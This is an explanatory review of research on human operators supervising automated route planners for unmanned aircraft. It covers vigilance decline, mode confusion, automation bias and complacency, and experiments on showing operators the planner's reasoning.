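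Students also left more images unopened after the first 45 minutes, regardless of how reliable the software was. An unopened image is closer to a missed check than a wrong answer is, because the operator never looked at it.

The late recovery suggests that the students had not simply run out of mental resources. They could see on the map that the aircraft were nearing the end of their routes, which may have encouraged a final effort. Wohleber et al. think that a slow loss of mental resources and a simultaneous fall in motivation both contributed to the earlier decline.

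Wohleber et al. also expected tired students to agree with the software more often, because agreeing takes less effort, but on the tank task agreement fell over time in both groups. They suggest that judging the software's advice is a task in itself, which the students stopped doing when they got tired. Given these results and those of Lin and colleagues, it is risky to assume that a tired or overloaded operator will follow a planner's recommendation.

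The participants were students with about an hour of training. More importantly, the software assigned the routes without error and the students had no part in that task, so the experiment does not measure how many unsafe routes people would miss. It is still good evidence that people miss more on a long, quiet mission.

Letting operators act on what they detect can help them stay vigilant. Wohleber et al. describe an earlier experiment in which people got worse at detecting threat warnings during a simulated mission of about 32 minutes. In a follow-up, participants who spotted a threat could destroy it with a mouse click, and their detection no longer declined.

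Real missions can involve far fewer than two tasks a minute. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013), people supervised several simulated vehicles for four hours. The vehicles scheduled their own work, sometimes imperfectly, and needed operator input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. On average, participants were distracted for almost half of the time, and their ability to stay attentive declined over the session.

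Some participants performed well despite being distracted. The best participant paid attention most of the time, but the second-best scored only 1% lower despite being distracted for almost a third of the session. He looked back at the vehicles periodically and helped the automation when necessary. Four of the top five were distracted for more than a third of the time. *Assessing the impact of low workload in supervisory control*, a related MIT thesis by Hart, studied the physical, social and mental strategies that people use to cope with such long, quiet missions.

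Periodic checking works well if the vehicles can wait, but an operator who checks every ten minutes cannot enforce a rule that an aircraft must leave a zone within 40 seconds.

Alerts could bring an operator's attention back when it is needed. Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues (2012), in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, had each participant complete one four-hour session with alerts and one without. The results suggest that alerts can help people who are distracted for much of the time, but may not suit those who can concentrate for long periods. Sending every operator the same alerts could therefore interrupt some of the most attentive ones for no benefit.

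### Planning a route around a tired operator

A planner could also take the operator's condition into account. Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2015), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators*, try this on a road network with six waypoints and several restricted zones. At each waypoint, the operator steers the aircraft's camera. If the picture is bad, the aircraft loiters and the operator tries again. At three of the waypoints, the operator also chooses the next road, and the planner chooses the rest of the route.

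PRISM's *Human-in-the-Loop UAV Mission Planning* includes code that models the mission as a Markov decision process, in which the planner makes some choices and fixed probabilities determine everything else, including what the operator does. PRISM is a program that analyses such models. For each picture, workload has a 50% chance of being high. In a typical set of values, the operator gets a good picture with probability 0.9 under low workload and 0.8 under high workload. After about ten pictures, fatigue multiplies both by 0.7, reducing them to 0.63 and 0.56.

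A rested operator succeeds 85% of the time on average and needs 1 / 0.85 = 1.18 pictures per waypoint. A tired one succeeds 59.5% of the time and needs 1 / 0.595 = 1.68. Each extra picture takes 10 units of time, so fatigue adds about 5 units at each waypoint, compared with the 60 units it takes to fly between neighbouring points. Fatigue therefore makes the mission a little longer but has little effect on which road the planner chooses.

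The operator's choice of roads does change the route. In one example, the aircraft starts at waypoint 1 and has to visit waypoints 2 and 6 using as little fuel as possible, with each leg using one unit.

| | Cautious operator | Operator who tends to enter restricted zones |
|---|---|---|
| Road chosen at waypoint 2 | Road 5 | Road 7 |
| Road chosen at waypoint 6 | Road 2 | Road 3 |
| Order of waypoints on the best route | 1, 6, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 6 |
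| Fuel used | 8 units | 5 units |
| Passes through a restricted zone | No | Yes |

Feng and colleagues suggest that the second operator might lack training or fail to recognise the danger under high workload. But they set the choice of roads directly in the model, so it isn't influenced by workload or fatigue. Neither could affect the route in this example anyway, because poor pictures only make the aircraft loiter, and Feng and colleagues treat the fuel for loitering as negligible.

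The example also shows a risk in designing such a planner. The planner finds the best route for its objective, given what the operator is likely to do. If fuel is the only objective and the operator tends to choose a road through a restricted zone, the planner uses the shortcut and does nothing to prevent the mistake.

Feng and colleagues can also set the planner to limit both mission time and visits to restricted zones. For an operator with the typical accuracy values, the fastest plan takes about 400 units of time and enters a restricted zone 0.75 times on average. Avoiding the zones completely takes at least 1,040 units. This trade-off changes most with the probabilities of the operator's road choices and fairly little with the fatigue values.

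Feng and colleagues had no data on a real operator and say they used "fictional numbers" for the operator, chosen to agree with general trends in human-factors research. They mention a vigilance study in which response rates eventually levelled off at 70 to 80% of their initial values. Their discount of 0.7 is similar, but they did not derive it from that study.

The code for a second version of the model, in which the operator's road choices are unpredictable, also appears to contain a mistake. Both results for a tired operator under high workload lead to a good picture, so this operator never fails. Feng and colleagues propose replacing the invented values with statistics from training logs and building a library of models for individual operators. To predict missed safety properties, the library would also have to record how often each operator chooses a forbidden road when rested, tired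 or busy.

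## Why operators misjudge what the planner will do

A rested operator supervising one aircraft can still send it into a no-fly zone by wrongly expecting the planner to route around the zone. Humphrey and colleagues listed this kind of incomplete understanding alongside workload and fatigue in 2016. A lighter workload may give the operator more time to notice the result, but it does not correct the mistaken expectation.

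### Lessons from the cockpit

An operator's mental model is their idea of how the planner behaves, which they use to predict what it will do. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) defines an automation surprise as behaviour that departs from this prediction. A common source of surprises is mode confusion, which arises when the system is in a different mode from the one the operator assumes. A mode is a setting that changes how the system responds, such as cruise or descent in an aircraft's flight management system. By these definitions, an automation surprise can occur without the operator noticing, and a missed safety property can be a surprise that no one has noticed yet.

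Much of the early research took place in airline cockpits. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode*, Sarter and Woods argue that the more options automation offers, the more its human supervisor has to know about the system, and that the supervisor must also keep track of which mode it is in and what it is doing.

One airline crew had programmed their descent, but the aircraft flew past the point where it should have started down. Air traffic control had earlier told them to level off at 29,000 feet instead of 31,000, and they had not changed the cruise altitude in the computer. Their mental model left out the connection between that setting and the programmed descent. By the time they worked out the problem and started the descent themselves, the aircraft was so far above its planned path that the computer sent it down at 6,000 feet a minute.

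*Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, a review by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, traces mode confusion both to operators who misunderstand the automation and to displays that show too little about its state. Either can lead an operator to take a wrong action or omit a necessary one.

### Why a planner is harder to predict than an autopilot

An autopilot holding altitude does much the same thing each time, so a pilot who knows the mode can usually predict the next minute of flight. An operator can predict much less from knowing that a planner is on, because the route also depends on the planner's objective, the other tasks and the other aircraft.

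Clare, Cummings and colleagues describe a simulated control station with these difficulties in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*. One operator supervises two unarmed aircraft, an armed aircraft and a boat. The operator adds tasks, such as searching part of the map, and the vehicles divide them by auction. Each vehicle bids how much a task would improve its own plan's score, and the highest bidder gets the task. The operator cannot assign a task to a particular vehicle, and the vehicles can swap tasks among themselves without waiting for the ground station.

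An objective can have consequences that its name does not suggest. When an operator makes "area coverage" a high priority, the vehicles ignore the search tasks the operator has drawn and stop actively tracking targets they already found. Both behaviors follow from the aim of covering as much new ground as possible, but an operator could easily take "area coverage" to mean "search my areas first".

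A small change in input can also change the plan greatly. Suppose two aircraft have to watch a bridge and a river, and the planner minimises their total flying time.

| | Aircraft 1 to bridge, aircraft 2 to river | Aircraft 1 to river, aircraft 2 to bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Still air | 6 + 9 = 15 minutes | 8 + 8 = 16 minutes |
| Headwind on the first aircraft's way to the bridge | 8 + 9 = 17 minutes | 8 + 8 = 16 minutes |

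A headwind on one aircraft's route delays it by two minutes, and the planner swaps the two aircraft's destinations. If the second aircraft's route to the bridge passes the hospital, the swap creates a new risk for that aircraft, even though the operator has given no new command.

Clare and colleagues' planner suggests a new plan only when it scores at least 5% better than the current one. This spares the operator some trivial changes, but a plan that scores 5% better can still use completely different routes.

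### Degani and Heymann's test

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a way to check whether a user's mental model of automation is good enough. As Bolton and colleagues explain, the analyst describes the automation and the user's model as two state machines, much like the automaton for the restricted-zone rule, and groups the automation's states into classes that the user has to tell apart. For a no-fly zone, the classes could be "outside the zone" and "inside the zone".

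The analyst then runs the two machines side by side. Write s for the automation's state and m for the state that the user believes it is in. The model is adequate if

class(s) = class(m) for every pair (s, m) that can occur together.

A hypothetical planner normally treats a hospital's no-fly zone as a hard constraint. When the battery falls below 40%, the planner switches to a reserve state that penalizes crossing the zone but does not forbid it. The display shows "PATROL" in both states, and the operator does not know that there are two.

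| Event | Planner's actual state | Display | State in the operator's model | Same class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol begins | Normal, outside the zone | PATROL | Patrolling, outside the zone | Yes |
| Battery falls below 40% | Reserve, outside the zone | PATROL | Patrolling, outside the zone | Yes |
| Operator orders a return and the aircraft reaches the hospital | Returning, inside the zone | RETURN | Returning, outside the zone | No |

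The model fails the test in the last row, but it became unreliable in the row before, because from that point the same order had a different result. Anyone looking at the aircraft at that moment would have seen nothing wrong, since it was outside the zone, as the operator believed.

A designer could give the reserve state its own label and teach operators what it means, or make the zone a hard constraint in both states. With the second change, the operator's original model would pass the test, because both of the planner's internal states would obey the zone rule. The test therefore does not require operators to know everything about a planner, and a display can safely hide many of the details.

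The result depends on which classes the analyst distinguishes. If the analyst had distinguished only "patrolling" from "returning", the operator's model would have passed even though the aircraft would still have flown over the hospital.

### Rushby's search for surprises

Rushby showed how to look for such mismatches with model checking, in which a computer explores every state that a simplified description of a system can reach. His example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew DC-9 and MD-88 simulators.

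One crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. When the captain set that altitude, he armed altitude capture, a function that would level the aircraft off there. Near 5,000 feet the autopilot automatically switched to a mode for levelling off smoothly and disarmed altitude capture, which was no longer needed. A tenth of a second later the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which cancelled the levelling-off mode and left nothing to stop the climb. The aircraft passed 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet a minute and levelled off at about 5,500 after the captain intervened. He remarked, "Oops, it didn't arm," but the function had armed and then disarmed, so he misunderstood the failure even after seeing it.

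Rushby gave the program a plausible mental model in which capture, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft reaches the chosen altitude or the pilot turns it off. He then required the model to agree with the autopilot at all times:

capture armed in the pilot's model = (capture armed in the autopilot) or (autopilot in levelling-off mode)

The program found that the two could disagree. The captain's actions are one way to reach a disagreement.

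| Event | Capture armed in the autopilot | Autopilot mode | Will it level off? | Pilot's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot arms capture | Yes | Climbing | Yes | Will level off |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | No | Levelling off | Yes | Will level off |
| Pilot changes the rate of climb | No | Climbing | No | Will level off |

Rushby did not know what the captain was thinking, but he argues that the method doesn't require this. To find error-prone designs, a designer needs only a model that pilots might reasonably form from their training materials. Test pilots' expectations are more realistic than a model written in a few lines of code, but the pilots can fly only a small fraction of the possible sequences. Rushby therefore offers the method as an addition to experiments with people. He also says he has no idea whether his description matches the real autopilot, so his result demonstrates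 the method but does not establish whether the aircraft's design is sound.

His description leaves out the exact altitude and records only whether the aircraft is near it. That works for an autopilot's modes, but a planner is harder to simplify. In the example of the bridge and the river, the planner's choice depends on a difference of one minute, and a description that records only "near" or "far" would omit that difference. Bolton and colleagues wrote in 2013 that techniques for checking continuous quantities could handle at most about six. Two aircraft have eight, because each has three position coordinates and a battery level.

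Simulation can handle more detail than model checking, but it covers fewer of the possible cases. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) combined the two methods in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* to find potential surprises for pilots early in the design process.

### Finding the smallest adequate model

A designer may want to know how much a mental model can leave out. Bolton and colleagues describe several attempts to find the smallest model that does not lead to mode confusion. Crow and colleagues proposed building a model from users' answers to questionnaires, then simplifying or refining it and checking each version by computer. Heymann and Degani instead start from the automation and merge states within the same class as long as this creates no inconsistency. In the hospital example, their method could not merge the normal and reserve states because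 the same order leads from them to different classes.

Combéfis and Pecheur automated the process without asking the analyst for classes, so the analyst doesn't have to guess which differences matter. In their approach, the user must know at each moment which commands the system will accept, and the system must never respond in a way that the model rules out. But this approach can miss the hospital problem if the planner accepts the same commands and shows the same messages on either route home.

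A smallest adequate model is a good specification for a display or a training course, but people may not learn it as written. Bolton and colleagues cite Donald Norman's observation that real mental models are incomplete, unstable and hard for people to "run" in their heads. An operator may understand the reserve state and still not think of it when ordering a return.

### What happened when people guided a scheduler

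Clare and colleagues tested whether operators work better with a planner whose objective they can change during the mission. Thirty people, mostly students, supervised the four simulated vehicles in two 20-minute missions. They searched for moving targets, tracked them and approved attacks on hostile ones. The orders stayed the same in one mission and changed every five minutes in the other.

Ten people used a planner with a fixed objective. Another ten could choose one priority at a time from a list of five: area coverage, search tasks, target tracking, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. The last ten could choose any combination of the five. A chosen priority had a weight of 1 in the planner's score. Unchosen priorities had a weight of 0.05, except destroying hostile targets, which had a weight of 0.

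| | Fixed objective | One priority at a time | Any combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average changes to priorities per mission | – | 28.3 | 12.4 |
| Planning sessions with at least one change | – | 66.8% | 35.5% |
| People who destroyed a target while orders forbade it | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Overall, the three groups did about equally well at covering the area, finding and tracking targets, and destroying hostile ones. Changing the objective helped most when the orders were simple. In the first five minutes of the changing mission, when the orders put searching for new targets first, people who could choose only one priority found more targets than either of the other groups.

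The same group committed all three violations. Orders prohibited destroying hostile targets for the first ten minutes, which is a safety property. The planner could not break this rule alone, because a person had to approve every launch. In this group, the armed aircraft also received a task to destroy a target only if the operator had chosen destruction as the priority. The violations therefore look more like lapses or misread orders than cases where the planner did something the operator didn't expect.

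Clare and colleagues first call the cause unclear and suggest inexperience, training or design. In their conclusion, they say the extra interaction likely led to the errors. That is plausible, but three cases are weak evidence, because all three violators would fall into the same group about 9% of the time even if the interface made no difference.

People who could combine priorities rated their own performance and confidence highest. They also appeared to know more about the mission. When messages revealed whether an unidentified target was hostile or friendly, they updated its label more accurately than people with the fixed objective. They did better than that group on questions about the mission too, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

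A few participants found the planner frustrating because its plans seemed poor to them. One did not understand why it left tasks unassigned while some vehicles seemed idle. Another, who could combine priorities, felt that a lot was hidden and wrote of having to "trick it into doing things". Clare and colleagues think participants probably did not know all the constraints behind the plans. Some of the plans that looked poor may have been good ones, and an operator who overrides a good plan because it looks odd can make it worse. (The next section deals with the opposite error, accepting a bad plan without checking it.)

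An earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues, summarised by Clare and colleagues, shows how hard it can be to tell whether an intervention helped. Six people planned missions for several unmanned aircraft and were told to maximise the value of the targets and minimise the time. The plans that did best on those two measures came from an interface that did not let people change the objective. But the participants said afterwards that they had also considered risk and other factors, which partly explains why their plans scored worse when they could change the objective. The lower scores may be acceptable if the participants were accounting for a safety rule missing from the planner.

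### How far training helps

Participants in Clare and colleagues' experiment worked through a tutorial, practised for 15 minutes and passed a five-question test, some on the second attempt. They could operate the station, but at least one did not always understand the planner's decisions. The training took about 45 minutes and covered little of how the planner worked, so the experiment does not show how much longer training could help.

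Airline pilots have far more training, and their experience suggests that practice reduces the problem but does not remove it. In a survey of 135 Boeing 737-300 pilots in the early 1990s, 67% of those with at least 1,200 hours on the aircraft disagreed that its flight management system still had modes they did not understand, compared with 28% of those with fewer hours. These are pilots' opinions of their own understanding, and a pilot may be confident in a wrong mental model.

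Pilots can also forget knowledge they seldom need. Bolton and colleagues describe work by Javaux, who began with a model of everything a pilot had to know about an autopilot and let the rarely used parts decay. The model then became prone to mode confusion in unusual conditions. This was a simulation of learning, so it doesn't show how quickly real pilots forget.

In the hospital example, training could teach the operator that the planner changes state at 40% battery. The operator would then have to remember this and check each aircraft's battery against it before ordering a return. That is easy with one aircraft, but an operator supervising five could forget to do it. If the change depended on something the station did not display, such as the planner's estimate of the wind, training would not let the operator predict it reliably. A separate label would be more dependable than training in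 both cases.

### Knowing the planner or knowing its limits

An operator may not need to predict the whole route if they can rely on a few limits. In *Checking formal verification models for human-automation interaction*, van Paassen, Bolton and Jiménez tested such limits for Paparazzi, an open-source ground station for unmanned aircraft. They modelled a surveillance flight together with the operator's task. In their model, the operator launches the aircraft only if the battery is at 12 volts or more, checks the battery about every 90 seconds, and starts the return when it drops below 10.2 volts.

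The model checker proved that, under these rules, the aircraft always lands at the proper site. When van Paassen and colleagues lengthened the interval between checks, the model checker found a flight that ended somewhere else. The operator in the model needs to know three numbers, but doesn't need to know how the software computes a route.

The proof applies only to an operator who never misses a check. To synchronise the flight with the checks, van Paassen and colleagues added a button to the model, absent from the real station, that stops the flight until the operator has looked at the battery. They also replayed flights from the model on the actual ground station with a simulated aircraft. The model and the station matched well, but the researchers had trouble generating enough different flights for a thorough test.

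Limits on the planner are most useful when they hold in every state. "The planner never enters a marked zone" is easier to learn and harder to misapply than "the planner avoids marked zones unless the battery is low". The operator also has to know what the limit covers, since the planner can still enter a zone that nobody has marked. Bolton and colleagues point out that some automation gives no warning when it reaches conditions its designers did not foresee.

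An operator needs to understand more to get a good plan than to get one that is only permitted. For example, an operator who wants the vehicles to keep tracking a target has to know that choosing area coverage makes them stop tracking it. This requires knowing what the priorities do, but not how the auction works.

Reliable limits matter even more when the planner is a language model, because a language model has no short list of modes for an operator to learn or a model checker to search. No operator could reasonably have predicted the rescaled coordinates in Sautenkov and colleagues' early prototype. If fixed software calculated the routes, an operator could at least rely on them to connect the points on the display, however the language model had chosen those points.

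## Why operators accept a flawed plan

Operators sometimes approve a bad route even though the evidence against it is on the screen. Suppose the authorities close an area of airspace. A notice appears in the operator's message window, but nobody adds the closure to the planner's map. Ten minutes later, the planner recommends a route across the closed area. The operator could catch the error by reading one message, but approves the route.

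### Automation bias, complacency, misuse and disuse

Researchers call it misuse when someone accepts incorrect advice from automation, and disuse when someone rejects correct advice. The operator in the example misused the planner's recommendation. It would have been disuse if the planner's map had included the closure and the operator had rejected a good route around it to draw a slower one by hand.

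Both words describe what the operator did but not why. One explanation for misuse is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without adequately checking other evidence. An operator who approves the route without opening the message window shows this bias. An operator who reads the notice but misjudges where the closed area is has also misused the advice, but not from automation bias, because they did check.

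Complacency is a failure to monitor automation that someone expects to work. Suppose the station normally sounds an alert when a route crosses closed airspace, but the alert program uses the same outdated map as the planner and stays silent. An operator who takes the silence as proof that the route is clear, and never checks, is complacent. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues say that incorrect advice triggers automation bias, while missing advice reveals complacency. They studied how people handled the first failure after the automation had worked correctly many times. One missing map entry can cause both kinds of failure at once, because the software recommends a route through the closed area and gives no warning about it.

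### Measuring reliance

If a researcher knows which plans were bad, a log of approvals is enough to count misuse and disuse. There are four possible results: the operator accepts a good plan, rejects a good plan, rejects a bad plan or accepts a bad plan. Signal detection theory, which psychologists also use to study perception, summarises them with two rates:

H = good plans accepted / all good plans

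F = bad plans accepted / all bad plans

From these it derives two measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.4) is about −0.25. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the operator tells good plans from bad ones, and is 0 for someone who accepts both equally often. Bias, c, is negative when the operator leans towards accepting whatever the planner recommends.

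In this table, with invented numbers, three operators each review 100 plans, of which 80 are good and 20 are bad.

| | Operator A | Operator B | Operator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good plans accepted | 64 | 72 | 76 |
| Good plans rejected (disuse) | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Bad plans rejected | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Bad plans accepted (misuse) | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Correct decisions | 76 | 84 | 84 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.09 | 1.53 | 1.39 |
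| Bias, c | −0.29 | −0.51 | −0.95 |

Operator B has a higher d′ than A only because B accepts more good plans; both approve the same number of bad ones. Operator C also makes more correct decisions than A and has a higher d′, but approves 50% more bad plans. If the bad plans are routes through closed airspace, A is a safer supervisor than C. A study that reports only overall accuracy can therefore present a change as an improvement even though it sends more aircraft into closed areas.

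Operators are more likely to accept a flawed plan when flawed plans are rare. If one plan in 1,000 is flawed, an operator who approves every plan is right 99.9% of the time.

### Where the operator's attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias, which psychologists had typically treated as separate problems. They concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when an operator has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Both problems affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

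On this account, an operator can approve the route through the closed area without a firm belief about the planner. Another aircraft needs a new camera angle, so the operator clicks the "approve" button next to the route and leaves the message window for later. If the route turns out to be fine, skipping the check has saved time and led to the same result, so nothing discourages the operator from skipping it again.

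Skipping checks can seem sensible. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) summarises theories of supervisory monitoring in which people look for information when they expect it to be worth having. Suppose a check takes 20 seconds and one route in 200 is flawed. The operator then spends an average of 67 minutes checking for every flawed route they find. That may seem a poor use of time when they have four other aircraft to watch, though it is worthwhile if the flawed route would have led to a collision.

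In Lin and colleagues' experiment, overloaded participants relied on the automation less, so a heavy workload does not always make people approve more plans. Busy people may check plans less, whether they then approve or override them.

The share of people who follow bad advice varies widely between tasks. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Manzey and others in which people handled several tasks at once in a simulated system, with an aid that diagnosed faults. The aid was occasionally wrong, and about half of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Overall, it still helped them diagnose faults and answer messages, so an employer looking at average performance would have had good reason to install it.

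### More automation and worse recovery

Manzey and colleagues also found that people who had worked at the highest level of automation did worse when they had to return to manual control. They recommended medium levels wherever operators need to keep their manual skills. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they combined the results of earlier experiments. Slides published by NASA state as a general rule that the more a system automates, the more it helps while it works and the more trouble people have when it fails. The slides link this trouble to a loss of situation awareness.

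When a planner lists three routes, the operator has to look at the map to compare them. A planner that picks a route and flies it saves that time, but an operator who has to take over faces the problems Bainbridge described, faded skills and no up-to-date understanding of the situation.

Jamieson and Skraaning dispute how far the finding applies outside the laboratory. They did not find the trade-off when they studied professional operators in realistic simulations of a nuclear control room. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study did not properly test for it. A fair test needs automation that clearly helps with routine work and then fails in a way that operators have to handle themselves, which is hard to arrange in a realistic control room. Professional crews who regularly rehearse emergencies may also keep skills that student volunteers never had. Supervisors of unmanned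 aircraft could resemble either group, depending on how often they practise without the planner.

Even if the trade-off is general, more automation does not necessarily lead to more violations. Suppose a basic planner produces 10 routes through closed airspace in every 1,000 and operators catch 60% of them, so 4 are flown. If a more automated planner produces 2 such routes per 1,000 and operators catch only 20% of them, 1.6 are flown. At the same catch rates, the second planner would lead to more violations only if it produced more than 5 such routes per 1,000.

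### Showing the planner's reasons

The NASA slides suggest that transparency could keep the benefits of automation while reducing the harm when it fails. Transparency is how far an interface shows the planner's reasons, assumptions and uncertainty. Many experiments use a three-level model that Jessie Chen and others proposed in 2014. The first level shows the software's planned actions, the second adds the reasons for them, and the third adds the predicted outcomes. When Australia's DST Group reviewed the subject, only five experiments had varied the level of transparency and measured the effects.

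In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016), participants carried out missions with a mixed team of unmanned vehicles, and a software agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan for each mission. Every participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency, and the agent was wrong in three of each eight. Performance, trust and usability ratings all improved as transparency increased. Response times did not increase, nor did workload, whether self-rated or measured objectively.

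Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, compared three displays in a similar task in which people defended a base. The first showed the vehicles and proposed routes on a map, the second added the agent's reasoning, and the third added the uncertainties in its plans. People performed better with more transparency, and their trust matched the agent's reliability more closely. Their workload did not rise significantly, but they responded more slowly, probably because they had more to read.

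Monica Tatasciore, Shayne Loft and others at the University of Western Australia have since run a series of experiments with a simpler task. For each mission, participants choose between two unmanned vehicles by comparing how long each would take, how easily others could discover it and how much fuel it would use. The criteria have different weights, and conditions such as rain can change the scores. A program called the Recommender suggests one vehicle, and the participant accepts the suggestion or picks the other vehicle.

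In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 students each completed 200 missions, and the Recommender was wrong in 25% of them. In half of the missions, a table showed only how the Recommender weighted the criteria. In the other half, the display also showed which vehicle it rated better on each criterion, with bar charts of the scores and the conditions it had taken into account. With the fuller display, participants had higher sensitivity, made correct decisions faster and reported slightly lower workload.

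### Bad plans that people still accept

With the fuller display, participants in that experiment accepted correct recommendations more often but rejected incorrect ones no more often, so all of the improvement came from cases where the Recommender was right. Their bias towards agreeing also grew. Operators A and B in the invented table differ in the same way. Participants also trusted the Recommender more, although it was wrong just as often with either display.

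The faster decisions may have the same cause. The bar charts were meant to help participants check the Recommender's advice, but they showed the results of its own calculations. Participants who believed the charts could skip the arithmetic and agree more quickly, while those who wanted to verify the advice still had to work through the map and the alerts themselves.

According to the 2024 paper, two earlier experiments by the group also found that transparency increased acceptance of correct advice more than it increased rejection of incorrect advice. In an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, however, participants given more transparency rejected less of the incorrect advice and became worse at telling good advice from bad.

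*Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) found no clear benefit from transparency either, in a task where an aid called Caskade recommended a manoeuvre to the left or right. Eight of its recommendations were wrong, and people followed these 60.6% of the time with transparency and 51.3% without. This difference could easily be due to chance, so it does not show that transparency did harm. Overall, participants accepted 75.3% of Caskade's correct advice and 56.6% of its incorrect advice, so they were not following it blindly.

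The automation's failure rate also seems to matter. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff and colleagues told participants before each block of missions how reliable the advice would be. Transparency helped people reject bad advice in the low-reliability blocks but not in the high-reliability ones, where Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people may not have examined the extra information closely enough. A planner good enough for real missions would be wrong far less often than any of the aids in these experiments, so its operators would have even less reason to study its explanations.

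The students in the 2024 experiment also learned after every mission whether the Recommender had been right. An operator who sends an aircraft through closed airspace may not hear about it for days, if at all, and so has less chance to learn when the planner fails.

None of these experiments tested a safety property directly. In the vehicle-choice task, an operator who accepted a wrong recommendation got a less suitable vehicle, which violates a preference rather than a safety rule. Operators may find it easier to reject a route across a closed area than an unsuitable vehicle, but not if the closure appears only in a text message.

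### When the planner lacks the information

Showing the software's reasons is most useful when the software has the right information but makes a mistake in using it. In the closed-airspace example, the reasoning is sound but the map is out of date. The display might correctly report that the route is the shortest one that avoids every closed area on the planner's map.

Mercado and colleagues' experiment is the closest to this situation, because the agent was wrong when it did not account for outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intentions. More transparency still improved performance. This makes sense if participants could compare the outside information with the agent's reasons and see what was missing. Similarly, an operator who has read the closure notice can check it against a list of the closed areas that the planner considered. If neither the operator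 nor the planner has received the notice, the list looks complete to the operator, and a fuller explanation may only make the operator more confident in the route.

Some errors in the 2024 experiment were also omissions. When the Recommender overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, for example, the rain symbol was missing from the bar chart but still appeared on the map and in the alerts. Participants had the information to find the omission, but the fuller display did not make them any better at rejecting bad advice. They had to notice the missing symbol within 25 seconds. Some omissions were harmless, so participants who found one still had to decide whether to reject the recommendation.

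A planner could instead show when it last received its data. An operator who sees "airspace data from 09:00" and knows that closures often happen during the day has a reason to look for newer notices. The label takes much less reading than a full explanation and directly addresses this weakness. None of these experiments tested such a label, and operators might stop noticing it after seeing it a few hundred times.

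Showing the planner's confidence is less promising. About half of the students in the 2024 experiment also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had learned meant 90% and 60%. On average, this made no difference to their accuracy. When confidence was lower, they rejected more advice, both good and bad, so they were more cautious but no better at telling the two apart.

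An earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter had better results with an aid for pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence as it changed were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. But the aid's low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so a pilot could do well by always rejecting it, and some reported doing so. An automated planner with an outdated map could assign high confidence to a route through closed airspace, because the map would not show the closure.

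### Time pressure

An operator may have only a few seconds to approve a route before the aircraft reaches its next turn. Chen and colleagues report that Mosier and others found airline pilots made faster but less accurate decisions under time pressure because they did not use all the available information.

Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject the advice in the vehicle-choice task. The shorter limit made their decisions less accurate and raised their workload. More transparency made their decisions more accurate, but it did not reduce the harm done by time pressure. With invented figures, if hurrying lowers accuracy from 80% to 74% with a basic display, it might lower it from 84% to 78% with a transparent one, which is the same six-point loss.

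Extra work has a similar effect. Tatasciore and her colleagues report that transparency did not make up for the accuracy participants lost when they had another task to do at the same time. An operator with several aircraft will often face both problems, so results from people who judge one recommendation at a time probably overstate how well a busy supervisor would use the same display.

### Letting operators choose what to see

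People might study an explanation more carefully if they had asked for it. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students. Each student completed 150 missions, and the Recommender was wrong in 20% of them. The display was fixed in some missions, and in others the students chose between the basic and fuller versions.

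Students chose the fuller display in 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it took no extra time and did not clutter the screen. Thirty-three of the 161 students never chose it. In the first experiment, students chose it more often for missions they expected to be difficult. A warning that a mistake on the mission would cost them more of their bonus did not reliably change how often they chose it.

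Choosing did not make the students more accurate than either fixed display, and in the first experiment it raised their workload. It may not help in the closed-airspace example either, because a route through a recently closed area can look easy to approve. An operator who asks for explanations only when a decision seems hard would probably approve that route without asking for one.

In the first experiment with fixed displays, the fuller version again led students to accept more correct advice (92% compared with 88%), but this time it did not improve their ability to tell good advice from bad. Tatasciore and colleagues suspected that this was because the students had seen part of each mission before the advice appeared and the two displays had alternated unpredictably. They removed both features in the second experiment and still found no gain in accuracy, though decisions were faster.

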